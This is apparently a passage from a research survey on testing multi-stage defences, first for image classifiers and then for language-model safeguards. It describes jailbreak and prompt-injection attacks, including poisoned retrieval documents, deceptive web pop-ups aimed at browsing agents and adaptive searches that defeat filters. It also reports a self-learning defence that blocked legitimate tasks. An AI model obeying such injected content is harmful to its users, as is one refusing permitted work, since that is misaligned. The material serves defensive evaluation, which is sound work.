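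Repairing one stage may disrupt the stages after it. Metzen and colleagues' detector takes its input from the classifier's inner layers, so retraining the classifier would change that input and make the detector's threshold unreliable. They avoided this by keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

Purifiers change the input of the classifier itself, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured the effect. They attacked nine defences that run extra computation on each test input, usually to clean it or to adjust the network. None was significantly better than a good fixed classifier. Four had started from a classifier that was already robust and ended up below it:

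| Addition to a robust classifier | Classifier alone | Reported with the addition | Measured with the addition | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer meant to stabilise the network's features | 53.9% | 57.8% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Purifier that adds noise | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Purifier guided by a second network | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Purifier that draws on extra images | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 407× |

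Three of the four losses are two points or less, so the safest conclusion is that these additions gave no protection, though there is some evidence that the third one did harm.

The apparent gain in the first row came partly from a flaw in the test. The developers ran AutoAttack on the original classifier and passed the resulting images to the repaired one. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the image unaltered, so most of the images in the test were clean. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy this way. They then altered every image to raise the original classifier's loss as far as possible, even if that classifier still labelled the image correctly, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

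### Losing earlier robustness

RADAR's retraining made some detectors worse against the simple attack they were first trained on. On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 detector's AUC against plain PGD fell from 1.00 to 0.95. The classifier and detector together were 61.1% accurate under PGD but 68.6% accurate under the orthogonal attack, which is supposed to be stronger.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this loss over a sequence of four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They started with small ℓ2 changes, then introduced warping, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring. The table shows robust accuracy when they fine-tuned on only the newest attack each time. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it.

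| Newest attack in training | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Training on warping had reduced robustness to ℓ2 changes. Training on ℓ∞ changes then restored it, but removed most of the robustness to warping. The average over the four attacks ends at 42%, but an attacker free to choose among them succeeds on nearly every image.

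Replaying earlier attacks during fine-tuning helped a great deal. When each batch used one known attack, chosen more often if the classifier was doing badly against it, accuracy against all four ended at 29.4%. A penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's scores raised this to 34.9%. Dai and colleagues derive the penalty from a bound on the difference between the classifier's losses under two attacks:

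L₁ − L₂ ≤ M(d₁ + d₂) + D.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the average distances each attack can move the scores, M limits how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If no attack can move the scores far, robustness can't differ much between attacks.

Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image did slightly better, at 36.0%, but the last update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4. Training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence of updates with replay and the penalty. Dai and colleagues reran the attacks against each updated classifier, but they used only standard attacks that the classifier had already trained against or soon would.

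Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports that networks lose robustness to earlier attacks as they adapt to new ones. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), fine-tuning on individual attacks lowered the sum of the robust accuracies, so the losses outweighed the gains.

Robustness can also decay during training on a single attack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares a classifier at its most robust point in training with the same classifier at the end. PGD failed on 10.2% of test images at the most robust point but succeeded on them at the end. The classifier still labelled the unaltered versions correctly, so a check on clean accuracy would have missed the loss.

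### Defences that update themselves in use

Some defences keep learning after deployment, which shortens the time an attacker can exploit a known weakness but also lets attackers influence what the defence learns. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) makes this point about models that adjust their weights using the unlabelled inputs they receive. An attacker who controls some of those inputs can steer the updates without touching the original training data.

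In *Continual Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) protect an image classifier with a second network that learns each new attack from a few labelled examples. The network uses a separate label for each combination of class and attack. With ten classes numbered from 0, label 23 stands for class 3 under attack 2, and the system reports class 3. It stores one typical internal representation for each label instead of the images, which keeps information about old attacks in less memory.

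Wang and colleagues assume that attackers know the classifier's architecture but not that the defence exists. The test images at every stage are made against the unprotected classifier, so the updated system is never tested against an attack designed for it. They observe that performance levels off as the defence learns more attacks and suggest that it could become a lasting defence, but their evidence covers only attackers who don't take the defence into account.

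*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a filter for language-model prompts when it detects an unfamiliar kind of attack, and reports little loss of performance on familiar prompts. But the developers restarted every filter from the same checkpoint for each wave of attacks, so the test doesn't show whether learning a later attack erases what the filter learned from an earlier one. Each wave also contained only one kind of attack, which is easier to learn than attacks that change in response to the updates.

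*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. Its system protects AI agents (language models that can use tools) without changing the model's weights. After each task, a judge looks for harmful behaviour. If it finds any, the system writes a rule about what to check next time. The system adds the most relevant rules to the instructions for later tasks.

They tested the defence with two automated attackers that query the defended agent and rewrite their prompts in response, up to a fixed number of queries. The table gives attack success rates without and with the defence.

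| Model | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% → 17.8% | 50.0% → 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.3% → 7.1% | 15.6% → 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% → 10.4% | 28.1% → 10.5% |

The updated defence therefore faced adaptive attacks, but the attackers could see only its answers, not its rules. Most of the benefit didn't depend on continued updating. In a separate run on GLM 5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time without the defence, 13.4% when Le and colleagues froze the rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when the system kept learning.

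A harmful answer that the judge misses never produces a rule. The judge was the same model as the agent, so both may miss the same harms. The judge also marked some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar ones. On one set of harmless tasks, the average score was 66.9% without rules, 64.7% with frozen rules and 63.1% when the system kept learning.

An attacker could exploit this by submitting borderline tasks until the system refuses useful work. Le and colleagues mention poisoned memory as a known risk for agents that learn from experience, but AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are designed only to obtain harmful answers. Testing the update process would require an attacker that tries to corrupt the rules.

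### What to measure after a repair

Running the old attack again shows only whether the repair closed the old gap. The developer should finalise the repaired design first, then build a new attack on the whole chain that accounts for the repair. *ATAC* (2025) describes a test of this kind for a defence of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence compares altered copies of an image and applies a correction if their internal representations drift in a consistent direction. One of the developers' attacks is designed to trigger the correction while raising the loss of the whole pipeline, averaged over the random alterations. It has access to every component, including the threshold that activates the correction.

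The test should also rerun the earlier attacks from scratch against the repaired chain and count an image as lost if any attack succeeds. Otherwise, a repair like the last one in Dai and colleagues' sequence could pass only because it resists the newest attack.

The developer also needs to account for false positives, because retraining can shift a detector's scores without improving it. Suppose a detector catches 60% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images, then after retraining catches 75% and flags 20%. Lowering the old detector's threshold might have achieved the same result. Before comparing attack success rates, the developer should reset the threshold so that the whole chain rejects the same share of clean images as it did before the repair.

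## Do the same lessons hold for safeguards around language models?

The main lesson carries over. Safeguards around language models often stop a fixed set of attacks and then fail when someone designs an attack against them. But testers need different ways to search for such attacks and to measure success.

Most of this testing covers two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Prompt injection is especially dangerous with agents because they can send messages or make payments.

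### What changes when the input is text

PGD relies on small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but an attacker can only change a token by replacing it with another. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to the token's internal representation, and a replacement is a much larger change. A gradient attack on text therefore has to test many candidates at each step. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens.

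Access to a model's weights helps a tester less than it does with images. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG, which needs the weights, with a search in which one language model rewrites an injection using only the target's responses. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the search 45.2%. They attribute the gap to GCG's instability with practical amounts of computation.

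Text also has no agreed perturbation budget like the 8/255 used for images. Some testers limit the number of tries instead, but the limit they choose can change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jailbreak methods under the same limits. On one open model, a method that uses a language model to refine its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five tries, and one that makes random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 tries, the random method succeeded on 96.0% and the refining method on 91.5%.

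It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Testers often use another model as the judge, and an automated attack can exploit that model's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked their successful attacks by hand. With agents, testers can often check the outcome directly, such as whether the agent sent an email.

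### Twelve defences in 2025

Of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in October 2025, three added text to the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used a separate filter, and two relied on information that the attacker supposedly lacked.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve defences using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model revises promising attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

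They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also warned that the figures aren't comparable across defences, because they tested each defence the way its original paper did.

The results in the table are easier to compare because they all come from running the evolutionary search on one benchmark, AgentDojo, where agents use tools such as email and calendars. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general model. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, so adding any other defence to it makes a multi-stage defence.

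| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | MetaSecAlign, static attack | MetaSecAlign, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% |
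| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% |

Four of the seven additions to MetaSecAlign left the success rate of adaptive attacks at 94% or more. PIGuard helped most, but with Gemini it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

This was a strong attacker. When it faced a filter, it saw the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It could make up to 800 queries per case but seldom needed that many. Against Gemini with an added defence, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Knowing how the defence worked also helped, raising the success rate from 76% to 95% when MELON protected Llama 3.3.

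Simple programs find adversarial images far better than people do, but in this study skilled people still had an edge with text. Both the competitors and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one competitor succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares a large group of people with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two.

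Automated attacks have since improved. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a search-based attack that succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier automated attacks given the same number of trials.

### Chained safeguards

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a chain of safeguards. On one dataset of dangerous requests, existing attacks never got through it, but an attack designed stage by stage got through 71% of the time. They allowed the chain a false-positive rate of 15%, which is higher than a commercial service could tolerate, but its models were probably much smaller than those in commercial systems.

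*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), an earlier summary by the same researchers, recommends two precautions besides testing the whole chain. Developers should give every refusal the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which stage blocked a request, and they should keep the models that serve as filters separate from publicly available ones.

### Three stages with one blind spot

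Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a defence for systems that retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. The attacker plants documents that support a false answer. The defence has three stages:

1. A screen checks each document for suspicious features before it enters the collection.
2. A ranking gives each retrieved document a trust score, based partly on how well it agrees with the others.
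3. Three language models from different companies answer from the same documents and vote. If they disagree, the system discards the least trusted document and asks them again.

The test used two sets of 100 questions. For each question, the attacker planted five documents and the system retrieved five documents. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Questions | Attack | No defence | Three stages |
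|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | static | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | static | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attacker was deliberately simple. It reused the false passages from the static attack and changed only their formatting, without running a search or querying the system. All 500 documents planted for each set of questions got past the first stage, which had relied on a single surface feature of the known attack. Removing that feature probably made the documents harder to retrieve, since the attack's success rate on Natural Questions without any defence fell from 79% to 56%.

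The other two stages then failed together because they relied on the same retrieved documents. The planted documents all supported the same claim, and this agreement could get them rated as more trustworthy than genuine ones. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this only when planted documents were in the majority, but on Natural Questions it happened once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set. When the voting models disagreed, the system could discard a genuine document and keep the planted ones.

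They also varied the number of planted documents directly:

| Planted documents among the five | Attacker's answer given | Agreement between the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every document was false. Using models from three companies did not make their errors independent, because all the models read the same evidence.

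On Natural Questions, the defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one under the adaptive attack. That didn't happen on HotpotQA, so it is safer to conclude that the defence gave no protection than that it did harm. One of the first stage's three checks was inactive in the tested version, so a complete version might do better against this attacker.

### Static and adaptive attacks on web agents

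In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for web-browsing agents. They added pop-ups to copies of ten sites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, but their buttons led to harmful pages or downloads. An attack succeeded if the agent took the final harmful step, such as typing into a fake sign-in form, before the defence raised an alarm.

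The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. It could try at most ten versions of each page and received feedback after each one. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, wrote the revisions and could change only the pop-up's wording and some background settings.

This modest attacker succeeded on average 91.99% of the time against eleven defence set-ups for agents that use a page's code as well as its image, and 91.87% of the time against ten set-ups for agents that see only screenshots. However, most of the defences had already failed on the new pages before any adaptation, when the average success rates were about 81% and 78%.

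The table gives success rates for agents that use the page's code. The older benchmark, VPI-Bench, has pop-ups that state the harmful request openly.

| Defence | Older benchmark | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not applicable |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
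| In-context defence (adds examples of safe behaviour) | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Switching from one fixed set of pages to another changed WARD-2B's results far more than adaptation did. Results from one static test can therefore be a poor guide even to other static attacks. SnapGuard did well on the new fixed pages mainly because their plain borders triggered its check on image complexity. Adapting the pages removed most of that protection.

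The definition of success also matters. In the older benchmark, the undefended agent tried to follow the injected instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful task in only 35.1%. A tester who doesn't measure the undefended agent might credit a defence with failures caused by the agent's limited ability.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for agents that use the page's code and to 38.9% for screenshot-only agents. The success rates they give for the original detector match those for the fixed pages, so the 0% probably doesn't cover attacks adapted to the retrained detector. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with agents that use the page's code.

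### Limits on real attackers

One reply to these results is that real attackers can't make as many attempts as testers do. *Fair ASR* (He et al.) points out that commercial services limit usage, look for abuse and suspend accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attempts to copy a model by querying it, adds that providers monitor for coordinated activity, although attackers may find ways around these controls.

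Limits on attempts can help. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that such limits made stronger models considerably more robust but had little effect on weaker ones. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

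A query limit has to be tight to make much difference against a good search, since Nasr and colleagues often needed only a few dozen. Account bans are less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker can plant text on a website without having an account with the AI service. The attacker may also be able to practise on a different model.

The evidence is mixed on whether attacks developed against one model work on another. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two other models with the same defences. The pages succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations of model, defence and agent type. However, those two models were about as easy to fool without a defence as with one. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

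Testers can also measure how much a defence raises an attacker's costs. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a success as

average effort per case / success rate,

and divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attack averages 5 queries and succeeds half the time without a defence, so each success costs 10 queries. If the defended system takes 40 queries on average and the attack succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs 200, and the defence has raised the cost 20-fold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures cost in dollars instead. As with images, both measures are only as good as the attack behind them.

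### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Some defences restrict what an agent can do after reading an injection, so they don't depend on detecting it. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before reading untrusted material, and tracks where data came from so that untrusted text can't authorise a sensitive action.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs like CaMeL because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that such designs work only for a limited set of tasks.

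Ma and colleagues tested several defences with a weaker attacker than Nasr and colleagues used. It had six rounds, did not know which defence it faced, and learned only how often each injection succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, it still raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against Progent, it succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

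The difference was larger when users left more decisions to the agent. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in a document. Progent and two similar designs, DRIFT and ROPE, never let through more than 11% for any kind of task. Progent and ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Several of the researchers also helped design ROPE.

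Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attacker who knew how it worked. The static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent. With Progent, the static attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they used a single handwritten attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect the wording meant to persuade the model that sets Progent's permissions also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. A cycling attack could look for wording that works on both.

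Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

Restrictions on actions, like the certificates available for some image classifiers, can rule out certain failures whatever the attacker tries, provided the rules are correct. But they don't prevent jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself, or false answers like those in Mohanty and colleagues' study. They are also hard to apply when untrusted text has to trigger an action, as when a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar. In some designs, the user must approve such actions, but an attacker can try to deceive the user, and people tire of checking requests.

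*Only What You've Signed up For* (October 2026), a paper on restricting agents, observes that evaluations of prompt-injection defences often still rely on static tests. In June, Narisetty and colleagues made the same criticism of most headline results for designs that restrict actions. They had not tested Progent against an optimised attack, or against one that reaches its goal using only permitted actions.

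## How can a tester tell a strong defence from a weak attack?

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is too weak to find the inputs that would beat it. A tester can't tell which from the success rate alone, but can check the attack itself, because a sound attack must behave in certain ways whatever the defence. Carlini and colleagues collected many such checks in 2019, choosing each because it would have exposed flaws in earlier evaluations. They warn against following the list mechanically, because an ineffective defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one.

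### Checks for any attack

An attack's success rate should never fall as the perturbation budget grows. If it does, the attack is missing solutions, as happened in the tests of RADAR. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can then do better than guessing. This benchmark doesn't suit a chain with a detector, which may well reject a grey image. The tester should allow the full range of 1 and confirm that the attack succeeds, since the attacker can then replace the image with an ordinary photograph of another class. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate will reject about one in 20 of these photographs, but the attacker can pick a different one.

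Pintor and colleagues turned the unlimited attack into an automatic check and ran it on ten images per model. The attack failed on all ten against a defence by Stutz and colleagues, and on three or four against an adversarially trained classifier by Carmon and colleagues. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) searched for better attacks on defences from the same two groups. Stutz's defence had 77.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 26.9% under the attack their search found, while Carmon's had 59.53% and 59.51%. A failed check is therefore a reason to look for a better attack, but it doesn't prove that the reported figure is wrong.

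Adding steps and restarts should eventually stop changing the attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the rate stays the same. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks with full access to the model usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite one case that needed a million. A cycling attack divides its steps between stages, so it needs more steps in total to attack each stage as thoroughly as an attack on that stage alone would.

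Pintor and colleagues measure whether a run has settled by tracking the lowest loss so far and computing

drop over the last 10 steps / drop over the whole run.

One sign that an attack stopped too early is that its last ten steps produced 1% or more of the total drop in its lowest loss. If the lowest loss fell from 5 to 2 over the whole run, and from 2.3 to 2 in the last ten steps, those steps produced 0.3/3, or 10%, of the drop, and the attack needs more steps. For a cycling attack, a tester can use the joint shortfall instead of the loss, and should measure the drop over several complete cycles.

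An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the static attack. But *RATION* (2026), which describes a system that controls AI agents' access according to risk, reports that a fixed attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded less often than the benchmark's static attacks. The static attacks had already been optimised over many rounds against another agent, which may explain the difference. The researchers also ran two iterative attacks, with up to 200 runs of the agent per task. A tester whose adaptive attack does worse than the static ones still needs to search for a stronger attack, and can start from the best static attacks.

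Averages can hide the same fault, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input. Suppose an adaptive attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images and a static attack succeeds on 40. If 10 of those 40 are not among the 60, the adaptive attack has missed ten solutions that the static attack found. Attacks that use only the model's outputs should rarely succeed where a gradient attack fails. When they do, gradient masking is a likely cause. Random search, with at least 10,000 random changes per image, is another check that needs little compute.

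Inputs with a higher loss should also succeed more often, which wasn't true in the earlier majority-vote example. The tester can check this by saving the inputs from the search and computing an AUC for the loss, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful input has a higher loss than a randomly chosen failed one. A value near 0.5 means that raising the loss doesn't help the attack. The calculation needs some successes, which the tester can get by increasing the budget or loosening the detector's threshold.

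### Planting an adversarial example

These checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. A more direct test, from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, is to run the attack on a version of the defence that certainly has a weakness:

1. Take a clean image. Draw many random versions of it from well inside the budget, and at least one from the budget's edge.
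2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner versions one label and the edge versions another. At least one permitted input now gets a different label from the clean image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier and record how often it finds such an input.
5. Give random search about the same number of tries. If it does as well as the attack, the attack is poor or the test is too easy.

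If a defence includes a detector, the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the planted input must also pass the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still succeed here, because a detector built for the original task may reject very little on the new one. The inverted version therefore plants an input that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a rejected input. An attack has to do well on both versions. If the defence has more stages, the tester should confirm that the planted input gets past all of them.

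Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test, with a pass mark of 95%, to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of two defences that nobody had yet broken. For one of these two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because part of the network that should have stayed fixed kept changing during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted example every time, and the real defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

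The other was a detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also imitated the internal features of an unaltered image. It scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

A flawed evaluation can still pass the test. In one that did, the attack worked correctly, but the developers had given it the classifier's own prediction instead of the correct label. As a result, when the classifier already got an image wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because the rebuilt classifier makes no mistakes on clean images.

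An attack can also break a defence and still fail the test, as four attacks did. One was the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot detector. Zimmermann and colleagues take that attack's imperfect score as a hint that an even stronger attack exists.

### Taking the chain apart

The tester should attack each stage of a multi-stage defence alone before attacking the full chain. An attack that can't beat the bare classifier is unlikely to reveal anything about the full chain. The tester then removes one stage at a time and runs a new attack on what remains, since inputs tuned to the full chain may work poorly against the shorter one.

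Some of the results have to stand in a fixed order. Suppose that a detector examines the original input and can only accept or reject it, while a purifier cleans the input before classification. The tester obtains these success rates:

| Stages attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 99% |
| Classifier and detector | 70% |
| Purifier and classifier | 40% |
| Detector, purifier and classifier | 55% |

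Any input that beats all three stages also beats the purifier and classifier without the detector, so the 40% must be at least 15 percentage points too low. The tester can prove this by removing the detector and replaying the inputs that beat the full chain.

However, removing the purifier can raise or lower the attack's true success rate, because a purifier changes what the classifier receives. The fall from 70% to 55% could be due to real protection or to the attack having a poor gradient through the purifier. An attack with a better gradient would help to tell which.

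Carlini and colleagues add two checks. If a defence relies on random numbers, the tester should first hold them constant. If the attack still fails, it has some other problem. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall. Many defences also include changes made for other reasons, such as recovering lost accuracy. The tester should remove the protective parts and attack what is left. If that still looks robust, the other changes are probably interfering with the attack.

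### Logging the stages and reading the curves

At every step, the tester should record which stage the attack targeted, each stage's score and verdict, how much of the budget the input uses, the length of each gradient and the angle between them. Only an input that passes all the stages at once counts as a success.

Counting success against each stage separately can greatly overstate an attack's success against the whole defence. Suppose that an attack on 100 images fools the classifier at some step on 90 of them and gets past the detector at some step on 95. It must have beaten both stages on at least 85 images, but there may be only 30 on which a single input did both, which makes the attack success rate 30%. If a stage is random, both verdicts must also come from the same run of the defence.

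A log also shows where an attack got stuck. Pintor and colleagues re-tested Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that treats attacked images as an extra class. The original attack hadn't converged, and some of its inputs had got stuck in the rejection class. An attack with more steps and a loss that avoided that class cut robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

For a cycling attack, the tester can plot one curve per stage, showing how far the input is from passing that stage. The input passes a stage when that stage's curve is at or below zero. The curves will rarely be smooth, so the trend over whole cycles matters more than single steps.

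If both curves fall from cycle to cycle but end above zero, the attack probably needed more steps. If both level off above zero, the tester should try new starting points, shorter steps and other update rules. If the curves from all these runs level off at about the same height, and the gradients are clearly not zero, the defence may really be blocking the attack. This is the strongest evidence a failed attack can provide, but it doesn't prove that the defence works.

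If one curve lies far below zero while the other stays above it, the attack is wasting perturbation and should switch stages sooner.

Oscillation is harder to interpret because it can happen whether or not a solution exists. In the earlier two-value example, two runs with steps of length 0.5 each jumped forever between two points. One had a budget of 0.8 and kept stepping over a solution. The other had a budget of 0.5 and a stricter detector, which left no solution to find.

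| Run | Input | Distance from passing the classifier | Distance from passing the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution exists | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| Solution exists | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.1 | −0.26 |
| No solution | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 |
| No solution | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.4 | −0.22 |

Both plots zigzag, with the curves alternately rising above zero. A tester can tell the two runs apart by shortening the steps. The run that has a solution then reaches it. In the other run, the larger of the two distances is at least 0.056 for every permitted input, so the best joint result levels off above zero.

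Flat curves have several possible causes, which the log can distinguish:

- A gradient of zero length points to gradient masking, and the attack needs a repair such as BPDA.
- If most of the values are at the limit of the budget, the projection may be cancelling every step. Plain steps sometimes free an orthogonal attack that is stuck there.
- If the two gradients point in almost opposite directions, the orthogonal correction leaves nearly nothing to follow, and the tester should try plain steps or another starting point.

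### Why testers should see every verdict

A real attacker may learn only whether an input got past the whole defence. Testers should still see each stage's verdict, because searching with only the final verdict can take hundreds of times as many tries, so a short test would probably fail against a weak defence as well as a strong one. The extra feedback is fair to a developer who claims general robustness, because any input found with it is still one the defence gets wrong.

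Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) gave their attacker this kind of help in *PIPES*. Their defence screens the information that an AI agent's tools return, such as emails or restaurant listings. It checks whether each part contains the kind of information it should, and whether its source has the authority to provide it. For example, a restaurant may write its own tags, but it may not use one to announce a new platform rating of 4.9.

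The attacker was a language model that could rewrite one part of one response. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning and proposed actions, along with the defence's reasoning, verdicts and interventions. It could then revise the text, for up to ten attempts in total. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, the attacker succeeded on average 84.7% of the time without a defence and 2.3% with PIPES, over six sets of tasks. Against the three other defences, the averages were about 11%, 21% and 34%.

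The attacker's successes elsewhere show that the attack can work, which makes its failure against PIPES more informative. But the attacker had only ten attempts, was also Gemma 4 31B, and controlled only one part of the response. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't run the same attacker without the feedback, so their results don't show how much the feedback helped.

The results for the second agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, show why every test needs an undefended baseline. The attacks never succeeded on 20 shopping tasks, even with no defence, so the 0% attack success rate under all four defences is no evidence in their favour.

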